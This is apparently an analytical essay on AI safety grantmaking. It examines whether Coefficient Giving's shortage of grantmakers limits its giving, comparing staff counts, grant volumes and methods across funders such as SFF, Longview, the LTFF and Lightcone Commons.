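If careful investigation made Coefficient Giving's staff shortage worse than necessary, funders with lighter methods should be able to move as much money with fewer people. The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives rough figures for a dozen of them. Its staff counts are estimates that include support staff, and several of its 2026 totals are targets or forecasts.

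| Funder | Who judges the grants | AI safety staff | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Full-time grantmakers | 75 | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Full-time advisers to donors | 18 | $60 million | Up to $200 million |
| SFF | 12 part-time recommenders | 10, besides the recommenders | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | 15 part-time evaluators | 2, besides the evaluators | None | $45 million |
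| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | One full-time manager | 1 | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund, then Transformative AI Fund | Part-time managers, then a full-time head | 1 | $1.2 million | $4 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving moves about $13 million per person in 2026. Longview would move about $11 million per person if it reached its $200 million target, which it has since removed from its website. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which fills urgent gaps on behalf of several donors, would move $40 million with one person. However, the bulletin also cites an estimate of only $25 million for the same year, and most of that is a lump sum with no breakdown.

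### Part-time recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives away money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through what it calls the S-Process. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), part-time recommenders read the applications, estimate how much good each additional dollar given to each applicant would do, then discuss and revise their estimates. Tallinn states how far he wants to defer to each recommender, software simulates how the money would then be divided, and he can adjust the result.

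Suppose a recommender values the first $100,000 for one group at 10 points per dollar and the next $100,000 at 4, and values a rival group at 6 points per dollar. The first group gets its first $100,000 before the rival gets anything, but gets the next $100,000 only after the rival is funded. Recommenders using this method have to say when a good group has enough funding, which a simple yes or no does not require.

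The Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders allocated $34.33 million in 2025. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander as one of the twelve recommenders in 2024, and he says the work takes a month or two. Even if all twelve worked full-time for two months, they would supply two years of work, which is about $17 million allocated per full-time year. Counting the ten or so permanent staff who run the process would reduce that to about $3 million. Recommenders also bring knowledge from their ordinary jobs that a new full-time grantmaker would have to acquire.

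In 2026 SFF again used twelve recommenders, but they recommended $63.13 million, of which a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, supplied $29.03 million. His money let SFF nearly double its recommendations without adding recommenders, so its limit had been money rather than evaluators. SFF had already indicated this in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which offered other donors a list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding.

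The process is quicker for recommenders than for applicants. Applications for the 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. The head of the company that runs the process admitted to confusion and delays, and said that some applications recommended by evaluators never went through. For faster decisions, SFF relies on about 40 people who can each approve grants before a round begins, from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

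Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a version of the same process that takes less work. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* invites anyone giving away at least $100,000 in 2026 to join as a funder. Funders can follow whichever evaluators they trust, and they split the cost of projects that several of them like. The organisers first expected a round of $15 million to $25 million and now expect about $45 million. Alexander is an evaluator, and Moskovitz is a funder.

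Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, now funds some AI safety grants through part-time evaluators, much as Alexander had proposed. His share of the SFF round is only about 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI this year. He may also have wanted the evaluators' different opinions more than their extra hours of work.

The FTX Future Fund went further in 2022 and gave outside people, called regrantors, their own budgets. It collapsed before most of those grants could have shown results. Manifund, an online platform where applicants post proposals publicly, still uses regrantors. It had about two staff and moved $7 million to roughly 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026.

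### Who else is short of staff

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small, early grants and relied on part-time managers, who spent most of their week on research, policy or running organisations. The July edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* estimated that their combined time equalled about one full-time post and that they usually made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth around $6 million in total. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. Giving fell to $1.2 million in 2025, and the managers closed the fund in August 2026.

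Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that he did not think "evaluator hours" were the largest obstacle to distributing billions of dollars well. He thought the field more badly needed people who notice important things others have missed and act on them. In his view, full-time grantmakers are good at getting through small applications, but the job gives them little chance to develop that kind of insight.

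His fund's history complicates this view. He and his colleagues stepped back partly because other work seemed more useful than making grants, and by then giving had fallen by about four-fifths. That looks much like a shortage of evaluator hours. But Parikh also said that legal trouble over grants to individuals, companies and groups working near policy had made him less willing to consider such grants, and more evaluators would not have solved that problem.

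The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head and set out to hire a second grantmaker. It accepts applications from anyone at any time because EA Funds expects many of its best grants to be ones it would never have thought to ask for. If that is right, Muehlhauser's team gave up a valuable source of grants when it closed its open call to focus on gaps it had already identified.

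Longview mainly advises rich donors, so its staff have to persuade a donor as well as judge a project. It directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice the 2024 figure. Ten of the 37 people on its website in November 2026 worked in its AI programme, whereas the table's figure of 18 is simply half the organisation's staff.

80,000 Hours reports that other major funders besides Coefficient Giving also say staff capacity limits their grants, but it does not name them. It thinks the field needs dozens of new grantmakers. In 2024 and 2025, however, several funders gave other reasons for turning down a Washington group that lobbied for AI regulation, whose director published their reasons. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising policy work than its donors could pay for, and an SFF recommender said much the same. Open Philanthropy's reasons included the scarcity of money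 for lobbying, which gets worse tax treatment than ordinary charity. The LTFF mentioned a lack of capacity, but only to explain why it could not give feedback. None of the four said it had lacked the time to decide, though funders word rejection letters carefully and policy advocacy is an unusual area.

Current vacancies don't fit the claim of a shortage very well either. In mid-October 2026, a month after Oehlsen had named staff time as the main limit on her teams, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles. At the start of November, Longview and two other large funders, Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, had none either. All four still accepted general expressions of interest. A funder can be short of grantmakers and still pause hiring, especially if its managers are busy training the last group of recruits, in which case managers are the tighter limit.

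### How many grantmakers there are

Hazell estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, but he spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. He would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90 if he included programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs.

The November bulletin counts 43 people working on grants in Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams. If all of them investigate grants, either Coefficient Giving employs most of the world's AI safety grantmakers or Hazell's range for the worldwide total is now too low. The July edition counted about 30, but the increase is weak evidence of new hiring because the bulletin probably changed its definition of grant staff. Between the two editions, its count of grant staff across all causes rose by 49, while its count of the whole organisation rose by only 37.

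In 2025 the director of the rejected lobbying group went through LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies for Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. Among those who worked on AI safety grants, he found nobody who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. The closest were a former fundraising executive and a few people who had worked at ordinary charities.

He had spent five years refereeing competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges scored every application against published criteria. He wanted AI safety funders to adopt a similar system and to recruit people from mainstream foundations who already knew how to use one. These recruits could judge budgets, staffing plans and performance targets full-time, while part-time advisers supplied the technical knowledge. He also pointed out that the recruits would cost far less than the engineers AI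 companies were competing for.

An LTFF manager replied that very few qualified people want to make grants full-time. Many would give ten hours a week, but assessing a part-timer's judgment takes as long as assessing a full-timer's, and the fund gets perhaps a quarter of the work. Part-timers also tend to leave sooner. Worries about self-dealing make it hard to offer high salaries. Another commenter had heard from grantmakers that a bigger team also needs more managers, who are even harder to assess.

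These are good reasons why the LTFF struggled to grow, but they don't rebut the proposal. Professional grantmakers at large foundations already do the job full-time for nonprofit pay, and Longview had hired one from the Carnegie Corporation for its nuclear security work. Such people would probably be most useful for applications and renewals, where much of the work is checking plans and budgets, and less useful for finding founders in a field where they know nobody. The director was hardly a neutral judge, since the funders he criticised had rejected his group, but trying his proposal with two or three hires would cost little.

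In his annual letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that the organisation moves more money per employee than most foundations of its size, but that a couple of big funders move much more. He attributed their higher figures to regranting, in which a funder gives money to other organisations, which choose the final recipients. He doubted that moving grantmakers from one payroll to another gains much efficiency.

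Coefficient Giving did something like this in September 2026, when it handed its career grants to BlueDot Impact, along with money to support them. BlueDot has made nearly 1,300 grants averaging about $7,000, and decides on career grants in 12 days on average. Small grants take a lot of time per dollar, so handing them off frees Coefficient Giving's own staff for larger ones, though Berger may be right that the field as a whole saves few hours this way.

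### Workers per grantmaker

Abramovitch, who runs a small fund on Manifund, doubted that 28 safety workers per grantmaker was too many. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would be responsible for about three organisations. He thought a grantmaker could handle many more, especially since many of the workers have jobs at companies or in government and need no grants.

The result depends heavily on the size of the grants. Funding the 28 workers takes three decisions a year if they belong to three organisations with yearly grants, but 56 if they are independent researchers on six-month grants. Another commenter made this point, and the LTFF has made 100 to 200 grants a year with one full-time post, which shows how far the workload can vary. A third commenter thought that other fields, such as space technology, have more grantmakers per specialist, though their applications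 can run to 75 pages.

The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who replied to Abramovitch wanted to count everyone who could work on AI safety if funded. Applications offer a partial measure. Grantmaking.ai, a scheme hosted by Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33 of them. Abramovitch's ratio would include only the people behind those 33, although someone also had to deal with the other 548.

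The same scheme is also evidence against a shortage of evaluators. Its reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and at least 58 of those received no money from it. A small volunteer scheme with little money naturally runs out of money first, and Coefficient Giving is in the opposite position. But the scheme shows that more evaluation does not lead to more grants unless evaluators also have more money to give.

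Abramovitch objected that almost anyone on Earth could be a potential grantee, so a ratio based on potential grantees would always justify more grantmakers. He is right that the ratio can't show when to stop hiring. That depends on how much the next grantmaker would add by bringing in new people or improving projects, compared with what the same person would achieve by doing safety work directly.

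### Five organisations and $50 million

Alexander's five examples were Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study the behaviour and abilities of AI systems; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Grants of $10 million each would total $50 million. SFF's temporary recommenders already fund such groups on the common-sense view that they seem good and short of money, so Alexander could not see why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to do the same.

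Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to these groups are much smaller than $10 million. Its published list of 2025 recommendations includes $1,133,000 for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS, but nothing for Apollo. More than half of the $2.75 million total was matching money, which the groups would receive only if other donors gave as well. SFF's grants show that part-timers can pick out good organisations, but not that they can tell whether one of them would use another $10 million well, which is a harder judgment and needs a closer look at the organisation's plans.

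A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* added that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser gave four explanations for their remaining funding gaps: a wish for other donors, the funding bar, recent growth and the queue.

His best answer is the funding bar. Alexander claimed only that the extra grants would do more good than harm. A funder that can save its money for better projects later should turn down many grants that meet that standard. If the five groups' extra plans fall below the bar, Coefficient Giving has good reason to hold the money back, and hiring someone to investigate them wouldn't change that.

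Another plausible explanation is that organisations want other donors. SFF designed its matching money partly to help groups find more donors. In December 2024, Benjamin Todd guessed in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that more than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to look dependent on an American funder. Another grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could solve that problem only by finding them a different donor.

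The remaining possibilities are that the groups are waiting in the queue or have grown since their last grant. Muehlhauser blames staff time for these cases, but that explanation is weak for these five groups, most of which Coefficient Giving already knew. Even at 100 hours each, five renewals would take 500 hours, about half of one grantmaker's investigating time for a year. They would move $50 million, more than the $30 million Muehlhauser expected from a new recruit in a year. If the grants were above the bar, it is hard to see why his team would leave them in a queue. The team might have judged that the same hours would do even more good if spent on creating new organisations, but then the delay would result from its priorities as well as from a lack of staff.

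Later events partly support Alexander's position. Within four months of the exchange, existing staff working with simpler approvals had recommended about $140 million for Redwood Research and Epoch AI. Neither group was on his list, but both were well known and able to use much more money.

Delay does more harm to people who have not yet started an organisation. Catherine Brewer of the governance team told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other job offers. Coefficient Giving gave them seed money for a new organisation, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. An established group can often wait a few months for its next grant, so cases like this are better evidence for the value of more grantmakers than Alexander's five cases.

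Muehlhauser also said that he had unfavourable information about some SFF grantees and wondered whether evaluators with more time would still have funded them. 80,000 Hours calls the general problem adverse selection, meaning that a project may still be looking for money because other funders had good reasons to refuse it. A commenter suggested that Muehlhauser tell SFF which of his explanations applied to which applicant. This would take him little time, and SFF would learn whether Coefficient Giving had doubts about a group or had not got to it yet.

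### The appeal for more donors

In October 2025, shortly before changing its name to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy asked other donors to join it, although it says it is short of people and not of money. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that the organisation can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

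Two of its four reasons concern where the money comes from. Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects, such as AI policy work by certain conservative groups. Many other groups need a particular kind of donor. A European policy institute, for example, is more persuasive in Brussels with European money. Some of the best grantees also want less than half of their income to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving may still be short of staff, but hiring more grantmakers wouldn't close the funding gap for a group that can't take more of Good Ventures' money.

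When grantees limit how much of their funding comes from a single source, they can also create an unofficial match, because each outside dollar allows Good Ventures to give about one more. Suppose a dollar to such a group does one unit of good, the same as Good Ventures' marginal dollar elsewhere. An outside dollar then brings the group two dollars, which do two units of good. But if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on another grant, the outside donor has added only one unit, since the other would have happened anyway. The match doubles the donor's effect only if Good Ventures' dollar would have sat unused. A shortage of grantmakers could therefore make outside money more valuable, although the apparent conflict suggests the opposite.

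The appeal also argues that a field with one dominant funder needs other funders to correct that funder's mistakes. Its example is technical safety research, where Open Philanthropy was slow to increase its grants and was glad that AISTOF had already been funding some of the work. AISTOF brought its own judgment and staff time, so it could help with a shortage of either.

The remaining reason is that the whole field is underfunded, so even adding money to known opportunities does a lot of good. This is harder to reconcile with a staff limit. As evidence, the appeal compares AI safety with climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, about 20 times as much as the appeal estimates for AI safety in 2024. That may show society should spend more on AI safety. But if Good Ventures has money waiting and staff already know of good projects, one would expect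 Good Ventures to fund them first. Outside donors would be needed only for projects that Good Ventures can't or won't support, or that fall below its bar.

Advising new donors also takes staff time. By the time of the appeal, Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 of them on AI safety and offering each a portfolio to suit their interests. Someone has to find and investigate every grant in those portfolios, so the appeal could make a shortage of grantmakers worse by attracting more donors. Donors who give through Longview or AISTOF, both of which the appeal recommends, add less to this work because those funders do their own investigations.

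The organisation did not publish a calculation behind the 2 to 5 times figure, and it had an interest in attracting donors. The figure may also have changed since. Later that month, Good Ventures became willing to consider some of the areas it had left, which should reduce the advantage of outside money. In 2026 it greatly increased its AI giving. If that has pushed it toward less promising grants, the advantage could have grown instead.
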